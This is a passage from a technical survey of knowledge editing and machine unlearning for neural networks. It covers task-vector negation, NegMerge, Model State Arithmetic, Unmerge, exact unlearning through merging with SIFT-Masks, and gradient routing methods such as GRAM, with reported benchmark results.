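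They made 10,000 edits one at a time, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit in their usual sequential forms had failed after about 2,000. AlphaEdit lasted longer in the reproduction, possibly because the standard set-up there groups 100 edits into each update. With the new method, Qwen3-8B still had 91.3% success on CounterFact, down from 98.8% after the first 1,000 edits, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality was 8.8%, but it had already been 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the later edits added little damage. Without a score for the unedited model, it is unclear how much damage the first 1,000 did.

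The running sums also suggest a way to remove an edit. A developer who has stored the edit's k and r can subtract its terms from A and B and recompute Δ. This gives the update that the other edits would have produced on their own, without the adjustment that plain subtraction leaves behind. It works only if the keys and residuals stay fixed, as they do when the developer edits a single layer and computes them from the original model. In standard MEMIT, edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones, so the recomputed update no longer matches exactly.

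### Questions that need several edits

Even edits that survive may not work together. ROME and MEMIT take the key from the end of the subject's name, before the model has read which fact is needed. Two facts about one person, such as where they live and what sport they play, therefore have the same key. A linear layer can return only one output for a key, so if the facts require different values v₁ and v₂, the output that minimizes the total squared error is their average, which may produce neither answer.

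*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) measured this effect. When a batch contained five facts about the same subject, MEMIT's success fell to 46%, but computing one shared value for all five kept it at 98%. Sequences of such edits remain difficult. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions that use edited facts. Its own method's score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

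A question can also have several correct answers. MEMIT's definition of the task rules out two different objects for the same subject and relation, and *SetKE* (2025) found that existing editors perform poorly on such facts. *A³E* (Piao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which one edit teaches a model that COVID-19 causes fever, and another that it causes loss of taste. The model should name both when asked for the symptoms. The *A³E* editor controls how strongly each edit draws on the model's existing knowledge during training, then merges the edits adaptively to answer the combined question. This improved the ability to combine edits by at least 22.45% without making single edits worse.

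Other questions require the model to combine edits. For example, one edit may change who heads a company and another may change that person's nationality, and a user may then ask for the nationality of the company's head. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested seven editors on questions that combine two to four new facts. In one example, the editor AnyEdit had inserted both facts, but the model failed to connect them and answered from its old knowledge. For models that process both images and text, *MemEIC* (Seong, 2025) adds a component that combines image and text edits and activates only when a question needs both.

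## Removing knowledge by subtracting weights

An edit replaces one answer with another. Sometimes a developer wants to remove everything a model learned from certain data, for example because a person has asked a company to delete their records. If adding a task vector gives a model what was learned in fine-tuning, subtracting one might remove it.

### Negation and its side effects

Ilharco and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced task vectors. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original:

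θ(unlearned) = θ − α (θ(forget) − θ)

where θ(forget) stands for the copy's weights and α sets the strength. To make a language model less toxic, for instance, they subtracted a task vector obtained from toxic text.

Subtraction reverses everything that the fine-tuning changed, which is usually more than the developer wants to remove. As with the single linear layer, it affects other inputs that overlap with the forget set. A classifier fine-tuned on photographs of trees may adjust its response not only to leaves and bark but also to green backgrounds and rough textures, which it also uses to recognize other classes. The fine-tuning does not discourage this overlap, because the training data contain only trees.

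*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) measured the damage in image classifiers. Even at the best subtraction strength, a classifier either lost between 1 and 13 percentage points of accuracy on the data it should have kept, or still recognised up to 26% of the forget set. Any stronger subtraction pushed accuracy on the retained data towards chance.

### Combining several attempts at forgetting

The forget vector also depends on settings such as the learning rate, and it's hard to tell which settings will give the best vector. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, combine the task vectors from several fine-tuning runs on the forget set, each with different settings. They average the entries whose sign is the same in every vector, set the rest to zero and subtract a multiple of the result from the model's weights. If the vectors were (3, 1, −2), (2, −1, −1) and (4, 2, −3), for example,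 they would subtract a multiple of (3, 0, −2).

NegMerge was tested on a classifier that had to forget a random 10% of its training pictures. Its average gap to a model retrained without them was smaller than the gaps for plain negation (1.62), an average of all the entries (1.75) and TIES (1.96). Subtracting only the entries with conflicting signs made unlearning worse.

Training on the forget set reliably changes the weights on which the vectors agree, but the model may still need those weights for the retained data, so the main weakness of negation remains. When Tang and colleagues made classifiers forget whole groups of classes, NegMerge and plain negation scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and both damaged performance on the retained classes.

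Merging can also combine an update that removes too much with one that removes too little. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, did this in a competition on removing sensitive content from a language model with seven billion weights. They trained two LoRA adapters with the same loss but different settings. One term of the loss lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, and two others preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set. They then merged the adapters with TIES.

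Part of the competition score came from a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. The attack's success is measured by AUC, which is 1 if it always ranks training texts above other texts and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.818 for the adapter that forgot too little and 0.022 for the one that forgot too much. The low value is just as revealing, because an attacker could reverse every guess and be right almost every time. The merged model's AUC was 0.501. TIES also gave a much better overall score (0.806) than a linear merge of the adapters (0.244).

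This balance did not carry over to new data. Xu and colleagues placed second among 26 teams, but their overall score on the organisers' unreleased data was 0.487, while the best score they list was 0.706. Their score for the attack fell from 0.997 to 0.048, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.02 or 0.98. They suspect that differences between the two datasets caused the drop. Some mixture of the two adapters will usually give an AUC near 0.5, but the right mixture depends on the data.

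The merged model had also lost unrelated knowledge. It scored 0.35 on 50 simple questions, such as the capital of France, while the original model scored 0.88. When asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, it answered with an endless string of sixes, probably because the forget set included phone numbers and other digits. The loss barely showed on a standard multiple-choice test, where the merged model scored 0.480 and the model that had forgotten too little scored 0.491.

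### Using a checkpoint from before the data

Negation starts from a model that has already learned the forget set. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, suspect that this makes the forget vector inaccurate, because the effect of the data becomes mixed up with what the model already knows. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, therefore uses a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training, from before the model saw the data:

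1. Fine-tune the old checkpoint θ₀ on the forget set, which gives θ₁. The forget vector is θ₁ − θ₀.
2. If retained data are available, also fine-tune θ₀ on a sample as large as the forget set, which gives θ₂.
3. Compute θ(unlearned) = θ − α (θ₁ − θ₀) + β (θ₂ − θ₀), where θ is the final model.

The main test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on all 200 authors and then removed what it had learned about 20 of them. As a reference, they trained a model on only the other 180. A separate language model judged which of several candidate answers each of the unlearned model's replies most resembled. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of replies about the removed authors that did not match the true answer, and "recovered" is the share that matched the reference model's answer. RMU is a method that disrupts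 the model's activations on the data to be forgotten.

| Model | Forgotten | Recovered | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Negation | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Model State Arithmetic, last checkpoint before the authors | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Model State Arithmetic, checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
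| Reference model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

RMU removed more of the true answers and better preserved what the model knew about the other authors. But the resulting model often refused to answer questions about the removed authors, which could reveal which authors had been removed. Model State Arithmetic produced a model closer to one that had never seen the data, though fewer than half of their replies matched.

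Model State Arithmetic did best when the forget set contained false information that had overwritten facts the model had learned. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 64.8% of questions about certain real people and things before training on such documents, and 44.3% afterwards. Model State Arithmetic raised the score to 64.0%, while ordinary negation raised it to only 44.5%.

Another experiment tested whether the checkpoint has to predate the data. The researchers trained a smaller Llama model on the fictional authors and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. They compared the unlearned models with the reference using a statistical test, in which a low p-value means the two clearly differ. The p-value was 0.70 with a checkpoint saved before training on the fictional authors, and about one in a billion with a checkpoint saved after that training but before the web text.

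Even a good forget vector only estimates what the final model learned from the forget set. It is based on what the old checkpoint would learn from that set, but the final model learned from the set alongside other data, and later updates may have adjusted to what it learned, as update B did to A on the linear layer. Using the method also requires having a suitable checkpoint and knowing when the data entered training.

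### Unmerge: finding the part to subtract

Unmerge, a method by Tang and colleagues, needs no fine-tuning on the forget set. It starts with the task vector τ of a model trained on the forget and retain sets together, and treats τ as if it were merged from two parts. It finds a part τ_F to subtract so that the remainder, τ − τ_F, should behave like a task vector learned from the retain set alone. Tang and colleagues don't assume that joint training produced a sum of two such vectors.

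The method works on each layer separately. It runs both datasets through the model once and records the inputs that reach the layer. It then finds a small number of perpendicular directions that describe the forget inputs, and does the same for the retain inputs. Let the columns of Q_F and Q_R be these directions, and let P_F = Q_F Q_Fᵀ and P_R = Q_R Q_Rᵀ be the projections onto them. Unmerge looks for the τ_F that minimises

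‖(τ − τ_F) P_F‖² + λ ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ ‖τ_F‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The terms have different purposes:

- **‖(τ − τ_F) P_F‖²** is large if the remainder still responds to the forget directions. Minimising it removes the unwanted knowledge.
- **‖τ_F P_R‖²** is large if the subtracted part responds to the retain directions. It limits the damage to other abilities, and λ sets how much that counts.
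- **‖τ_F‖²** keeps the whole change small, which also limits damage in directions that Q_R leaves out.

The method restricts τ_F to the form B Q_Fᵀ, so it only has to find B, which has one column per forget direction. Let C = Q_Fᵀ Q_R hold the dot products between the forget and retain directions. The objective then becomes ‖τQ_F − B‖² + λ‖BC‖² + γ‖B‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives

B = τ Q_F ((1 + γ) I + λ C Cᵀ)⁻¹

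The new weights are W − α B Q_Fᵀ, where α again sets the strength.

The inverse matrix determines how much to remove in each direction. If the cosine of the angle between a forget direction and the retain directions is σ, the formula removes the fraction 1/(1 + γ + λσ²) of τ along that forget direction. With several forget directions, this holds for the principal ones, which the method can compute from C. Suppose τ has strength 3 along each of two forget directions, one perpendicular to all the retain directions and one identical to a retain direction. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 5, the formula removes 2 from the perpendicular direction and 0.46 from the shared one. At α = 1.5, the strength falls to 0 along the perpendicular direction and to about 2.3 along the shared one. Without the retain term, both would fall to 0, and the model would lose something it needs for the retained data.

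Tang and colleagues prove upper bounds on how strongly the remaining weights respond to forget inputs and on how much the subtraction changes the response to retain inputs. The bounds apply to each layer separately, so they do not cover how a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. They also do not limit how far the edited model can be from a retrained one, so they explain the objective but do not guarantee unlearning.

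### Tests on image classifiers

In the main tests, Tang and colleagues tried to make ResNet-50, an image classifier, forget groups of related classes such as trees. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without those classes. They measured the gap between the two models' accuracies on the forget set, the retain set and new test pictures, subtracted each gap from 1, and multiplied the three results. A score of 1 means the two models have identical accuracies on all three sets.

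They also compared two ways of choosing the forget directions. One takes the directions in which the forget inputs vary most. The other trains a simple classifier to tell each forgotten class from the retained data and uses the directions that classifier responds to. The table gives results for models that started from pretrained weights. The CIFAR-100 columns average results over three groups of five classes, and the last column covers ten dog and cat classes from TinyImageNet.

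| Method | CIFAR-100: forget accuracy | CIFAR-100: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: score | TinyImageNet: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 80.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Negation | 2.3 | 72.8 | 0.858 | 0.789 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 73.5 | 0.860 | 0.816 |
| SalUn (trains selected weights on random labels) | 6.1 | 80.5 | 0.937 | 0.844 |
| Unmerge, directions of most variation | 0.1 | 79.3 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
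| Unmerge, one direction per class | 0.7 | 76.9 | 0.950 | 0.990 |

The retain term accounts for most of the gain. With the directions of most variation, the score for trees fell from 0.987 to 0.480 when the researchers used only the forget term and chose the best α again. Adding the retain term raised it to 0.984. Changing only the later layers also helped, because forget and retain inputs share more directions in the early layers.

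The best way to choose directions differed between datasets, and a developer would need a retrained model to compute the score that compares them. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest α that lowers accuracy on the forget set to 1%, which doesn't require a retrained model. In five of six tests on trees, this rule picked the best value they had tried, but it failed in some of the harder TinyImageNet tests.

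The classifier experiments approximated B by starting from τQ_F and taking 100 optimisation steps towards the exact solution. For some settings, this stopped well short of the solution. When tuned separately, the exact formula did about as well or better in five of six tests on trees, but in the sixth it scored 0.65, compared with 0.96 for the approximation.

On ViT-S, a small vision transformer, the best version of Unmerge scored 0.9975 and SalUn scored 0.9949, a tiny difference. Unmerge took 34 seconds, compared with 474 for SalUn.

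A model can score well on these tests and still hold the knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that blocking the forgotten classes in the unchanged model's output matches retraining both on their score and in resisting membership inference. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features could still identify the forgotten classes after every approximate method they tested, including their own. Unmerge usually brought the features closer to those of a retrained model than SalUn did, but the weights ended up no closer to the retrained weights than before the subtraction.

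### A test on a language model

Tang and colleagues also removed knowledge of 20 fictional authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the exact formula for B. At first, the forget and retain directions overlapped almost completely, and the model forgot both groups of authors at the same rate. The researchers therefore removed the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget inputs before computing Q_F. They could then set λ to zero, so this test provides little evidence about the retain term.

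| Model | p-value against retrained model | General performance | Probability of removed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Unmerge | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.20 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.650 | 0.12 |

Both methods had p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test could not distinguish either model from the retrained one, and the difference between the p-values is little evidence that one method is better. The researchers also gave Unmerge an advantage by tuning it with the help of the retrained model while running RMU at its default settings. They set Unmerge's strength to α = 64, far above the values of 0.5 to 2.5 that worked for classifiers, because the remaining directions contained little of τ. Unmerge required no training, and collecting the layer inputs took only 43 seconds, but the result comes from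 one model and one forget set.

### When the forget set has no direction of its own

Unmerge relies on the forget inputs sharing a feature that the retain inputs lack, and a random selection of training examples has no such feature. When Tang and colleagues tried to remove 2,500 pictures drawn at random from all 100 classes, accuracy on the forget and retain sets fell together at every strength. A model retrained without those pictures still recognised 85% of them, because it had learned the classes from others. When Unmerge brought the pretrained classifier's accuracy on the forget set down to that figure, accuracy on the retain set fell by 13 points.

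SalUn and a similar method that trains on random labels could lower accuracy on only the randomly selected pictures. But they left traces that helped membership inference attacks identify the removed pictures. The attacks were right 84–88% of the time, compared with 63–68% for the retrained models.

In another test, the forget set contained half of the pictures from each class of tree. A model retrained without those pictures should still recognise trees. Unmerge lowered accuracy to about 70% on both halves, although accuracy on the retained half should have stayed near 100%. The overall score still reached 0.97 because the retained tree pictures made up only 2.6% of the retain set.

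Both requests call for what Triantafillou and colleagues named "untraining", but subtracting a shared direction can only remove a whole subject. This difference also makes the small gaps reported for NegMerge on random pictures less impressive. When a retrained model still recognises most of the forget set, the original model is already close to it, so a method can do well by changing very little. In the tests with 2,500 random pictures, the unchanged models scored 0.73 and 0.84.

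Tang and colleagues propose a warning score that a developer can compute before changing any weights. The score is the share of the forget inputs' variation that the chosen directions capture, multiplied by 1 minus those directions' average overlap with the retain directions. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.17 for all the tree pictures and 0.07 for a random selection. It was also 0.17 for half of the tree pictures, so the score can show whether the forget set represents a subject, but not whether the developer wants to remove that subject. The scale depends on the dataset, and on TinyImageNet the score was only 0.07 to 0.10 for successful removals, so a developer needs to compare the score with that of a random selection from the same data.

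### Exact unlearning by keeping data apart

For all the methods so far, the evidence of removal comes from tests. A developer can guarantee removal by separating the data into parts from the start of training. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2025) describes the common principle, which is that each component of the system trains on its own part of the data, and the developer retrains only the affected component after a deletion request.

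The best-known version is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. With 500 users in ten shards, deleting one user means retraining on at most 50 users' data instead of 499. But the developer has to store and run ten models, and each learns from only a tenth of the data. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but it also increases the number of models and leaves each with less data.

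Retraining even one component can interrupt a service. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train different layers of lightweight adapters one after another on separate slices of data. To delete a slice, the developer switches off the layers it affected. They also train on the slices in several orders, so the system can handle more deletions before it needs retraining.

### Subtracting from a plain sum

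Merging can provide the same guarantee with a single model. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) treats each user or document as a task, fine-tunes the base model separately on each one, and adds up the task vectors, as in task arithmetic. No task vector depends on another task's data, so subtracting one gives exactly the model that the same procedure would have produced without that task, apart from rounding errors. The adjustment that caused trouble on the linear layer cannot arise, because the developer never fits one update to a model that already contains another.

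TIES breaks this guarantee because the sign it elects for each weight depends on all the tasks. Suppose three tasks changed a weight by −4, +3 and −1, and the trimming step keeps all three values. The total is −2, so TIES elects the negative sign and averages −4 and −1 to get −2.5. Without the first task, the total would be +2, the elected sign would be positive, and the merged value would be +3. Subtracting the first task's −4 from the merged weight can't produce that result, because TIES has already discarded the second task's +3. With a plain sum, the merged value is −2, and subtracting −4 gives +2, the sum of the other two tasks' changes.

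Kuo and colleagues propose SIFT-Masks, which fixes the signs before any training. It assigns each weight a random sign, and all the tasks use the same signs. After every training step, it sets to zero any change that has the wrong sign. In the example, suppose the random sign is positive and the three tasks end with changes of 0, +3 and 0, which sum to 3. Deleting the first task leaves the sum at 3, while deleting the second instead reduces it to 0. In each case, the remaining tasks would have produced the same sum on their own, because neither their training nor the sign depended on the deleted task.

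The fixed signs do little for accuracy by themselves. Their purpose is to give each task a mask that records which weights the task changed. When serving a user, the system applies only the part of the merged update that the user's mask selects, which removes much of the interference from other tasks. Earlier methods such as TALL-masks compute each mask by comparing the task with the merged model. Deleting a task changes the merged model, so the developer has to retrain all the remaining tasks to recompute their masks. A mask in SIFT-Masks depends only on its own task, so it stays valid after a deletion.

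### Accuracy and cost at scale

Kuo and colleagues tested the method with up to 2,500 tasks. On TOFU, with one task for each of the 200 authors, the plainly merged model gave the right answers a probability of about 10%, no better than the base model. The paper's figures for SIFT-Masks range from 94% to 99%. On three classification datasets with 500 users each, SIFT-Masks beat plain merging by 5 to 20 percentage points, and the paper summarises all four results as an improvement of 5–80%. The gain was smaller on a set of competition maths problems, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 22.6%. In a wider comparison of three models on four datasets, SIFT-Masks beat TALL-masks in nine of 12 cases.

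The test with 2,500 tasks used LoRA adapters to predict where users of the website Reddit had posted a comment.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | 0.59 | 38 MB |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 0.74 | 38 MB |
| TALL-masks | 0.73 | 3.01 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 0.82 | 3.01 GB |
| A separate adapter for each user | 0.86 | 95 GB |

A mask needs one bit per weight, or 1/32 of the storage of a 32-bit weight, so the masks for 500 tasks take about 16 times as much storage as one model. The system also has to know which task a request belongs to. In a test with news articles where this was unclear, the researchers chose the article whose words best matched the question.

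Deletion by merging requires up to 250 times less computation than retraining on the pooled data, but this figure from Kuo and colleagues assumes that all 500 users ask for deletion one after another and that the developer retrains after every request. Joint training then processes individual users' data about 125,000 times (499 + 498 + … + 1), while merging retrains about 500 task vectors. If 250 users asked at the same time, both approaches would have to process 250 users' data, and merging would have no advantage. For a single deletion, SIFT-Masks took 20 training steps, compared with up to 800 for joint training and 9,980 for TALL-masks.

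### Conditions for the guarantee

To save storage, Kuo and colleagues discard the task vectors after merging and keep only their sum. When a user asks for deletion, the developer trains that user's task vector again and subtracts it. The subtraction is exact only if the second training run exactly reproduces the first, which requires the same random seeds, deterministic software and an identical computing environment. The developer must also still have the user's data when the request arrives. Storing every task vector would remove both requirements but take far more space.

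The guarantee covers only data used for fine-tuning. If the base model was pretrained on the same text, subtracting a task vector does not remove what it learned during pretraining. The text's influence can also remain in another user's task vector if that user's data contain a copy. The developer also has to delete the mask of the user whose task vector is subtracted, because it came from the same data.

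Exact removal also doesn't guarantee a good model. It guarantees only that the model matches one merged from the remaining tasks, which may be worse than a model trained on all the remaining data together. In the test with news articles, Kuo and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B. Methods that lower the probability of the forget set left strong signs of which articles they had removed. They scored above 100 on a privacy measure where a retrained model scores 0, while the merging methods score 0 by construction. On questions about the articles to be kept, the model retrained on all of them scored 55.0, compared with 48.6 for SIFT-Masks and 33.1 for plain merging.

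## Training a model so that parts can be removed later

Subtracting a task vector can remove the effect of fine-tuning data exactly, but most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The standard way to keep a subject out of a pretrained model is to filter texts about it out of the training data. The developer then has to find all the relevant texts and train a separate model for each combination of subjects. A company that wants to offer detailed virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to pretrain two models.

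The methods below train one model on all the data, but confine most of what it learns from certain texts to a subset of its weights, which the developer can later delete or switch off. Researchers judge these methods mainly by how closely the model left after removal resembles a model trained without those texts.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique. In ordinary training, an error signal travels backwards through the network, and each weight changes according to the part of the signal that reaches it, its gradient. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by factors that depend on the training example. If g(a) is the gradient at unit a, then

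g(a) = Σ α(a, b) · g(b) · ∂b/∂a

where the sum runs over all units b that take a's output as input. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and an α of 0 blocks the signal on that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still helps to predict a text on virology, but only the chosen region learns from it. In the single linear layer from the background section, gradient routing determines which weights receive each training example's u kᵀ term.

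In one test, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories, routing stories about trees and forests to the new neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When they labelled only some of the tree stories and treated the rest as ordinary text, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled stories did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

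The advantage with incomplete labels comes from an effect the researchers call absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations. Other words that they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became aligned with that coordinate. Their explanation is that a region trained on labelled texts also responds to similar unlabelled texts and improves the predictions on them. In the linear layer, u is the error signal, so once the region predicts a text well, u is small and training on that text changes the other weights little.

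In early results at larger scale, from a model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the neurons reserved for virology raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology texts. The researchers then repaired the model with a little general text and retrained it on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on general text.

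### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the point at which the blocking happens. The earlier experiments blocked the signal at activations, which also kept it from reaching earlier layers and so distorted the gradients of weights that should have learned from the text. At the same time, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer could still change, because its gradient does not pass through the blocked activations. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero before updating the model. It dedicates a few weights in every layer to the subject that the developer may want to remove (in the experiments, one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons), and treats three kinds of text differently:

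| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | Whole model | Dedicated weights only |
| Labelled as general | Dedicated weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

The second row trains the model to work without the dedicated weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

To test the method on mislabelled data, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and then removed Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled information had leaked into the rest of the model. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the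 model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights.

A second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. One filter removed articles classified as biology from the training data, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the related subjects than the strict filter did. Absorption probably helped here too, since many articles outside the biology category contain some biology. However, the model needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same level on general subjects.

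### GRAM: one module per subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of extra neurons for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the large core module, which is always on (m₁ = 1), and each other Eᵢ is the module for one subject, with mᵢ equal to 1 or 0. GRAM has no router. The developer sets the switches for a whole deployment, and a module that is on acts on every token. This makes the modules more like LoRA adapters than like the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and they could interfere with each other in the same way.

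Training follows a different rule for each kind of text:

- **Text on one of the special subjects:** the core and that subject's module take part in the forward pass. The module always learns from the text, while the core and all other shared weights learn from it only with probability p_as.
- **General text:** the core takes part and always learns. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns.

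The first probability sets how strictly training isolates the subjects. The second gets the core used to having a module switched on.

### Measuring performance by compute

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. They fit a curve L(s) to these losses, where s is the number of training steps, and invert it to find the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. For a model M,

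compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of M) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and reaches a virology loss of 2.5 at step 60,000. Any model that ends with a virology loss of 2.5 then has a ratio of 0.6. A model that matches the fully trained baseline has a ratio of 1, and one that predicts the subject better has a ratio above 1. Much of the skill needed to predict virology papers is general English and scientific style, which a model can learn from other texts, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model knows 60% of the subject.

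Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities on children's stories. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also increased the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. When p_cr was 0, switching on a module lowered the ratio on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. At middle values of p_cr, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. When p_cr was 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them.

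In the larger experiments, p_as was 0.5, so the shared weights learned from about half of the special texts. Unlike deleting a FlexOlmo expert under the right conditions, deleting a module therefore does not guarantee that the data's influence is gone, and the evidence for removal comes from tests.

### Removing story topics

The first experiment used a model with 26 million weights and two million short stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data: one without any of the four topics, and four that each kept one of them. They also added LoRA adapters to a model trained only on the general stories, and tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

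| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM came close to filtering in every column. Among the methods that worked, the LoRA version scored lowest on removed topics, but this was partly because it was a weaker model overall. DEMix, the early design with one expert per domain, failed because its experts have no common core, so each one had to learn basic English from a small share of the stories.

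Removing the "Alien Encounters" module changed how the model continued a story in which a boy wakes to a whirring sound. With the module, the model introduced a small glowing alien. Without it, the boy found tiny robots working in the fields.

GRAM also worked with more topics. With 20 modules instead of four and the same total amount of training, performance on general stories and on the topics that were kept hardly changed, but removal became slightly less effective.

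### Switching on several modules at once

The second experiment covered subjects with both useful and harmful applications. The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a private codebase. Each GRAM module was a tenth as wide as the core.

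With at most one subject switched on, GRAM and the LoRA adapters both performed about as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training needed for five filtered models. When the researchers switched on all four subjects, GRAM performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone, but adding up all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category, including general text.

This is one of the clearest cases of separately stored updates working together without disturbing each other. It is more surprising because GRAM never trains with all the modules on. During training with complete labels, for example, no virology text passes through the cybersecurity module. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM does better here. The form of the modules is probably not the reason, because GRAM with LoRA-shaped modules performed much like ordinary GRAM in a smaller test, although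 that test did not include switching on several modules. GRAM may do better because its core learns alongside the modules, whereas the core under the LoRA adapters is already frozen when their training begins.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to LoRA, because the researchers describe only an unscaled sum of the adapters. Scaling down the sum might have reduced the damage, as it did in several of the merges described earlier, but it would also have weakened each adapter.

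Four switches allow 16 configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. The main comparisons cover six of these configurations: no module, each module alone, and all four together. From these results, one can make a reasonable guess about how pairs and groups of three perform.

### When half the labels are missing

Filtering performs best when every text has the right label. To test a less favourable case, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on the core and all the modules for unlabelled text and trained them all on it.

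With all four subjects removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on them, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower than filtering's (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers attribute GRAM's better removal to absorption. The labelled virology texts had already made the virology module good at predicting such texts, so it also took up most of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones.

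In this test, a random half of the labels were missing. A real classifier makes systematic errors and might, for example, miss every virology text written in an unusual style. A module that has learned only from typical texts may absorb less from the unusual ones. Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data as an open question.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the third experiment, the researchers trained GRAM at seven sizes, using more text for larger models. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because a larger baseline model learns more about virology that general text cannot teach. After removal, however, the larger models still predicted virology texts better than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

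The largest GRAM model performed better on virology, with the module on, than the smaller sizes would suggest. The researchers traced this to how they added up gradients from several small batches before each update. At smaller sizes, gradients from general text had got into the modules' totals and diluted what the modules learned from their own subjects, and the researchers had compensated by using the special texts three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but still used the special texts that often. In a separate comparison at 200 million weights, the fix alone raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.7. A developer who finds that a module has learned too little should check which texts contributed to its gradients.

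### NULLs: a set of neurons for every document

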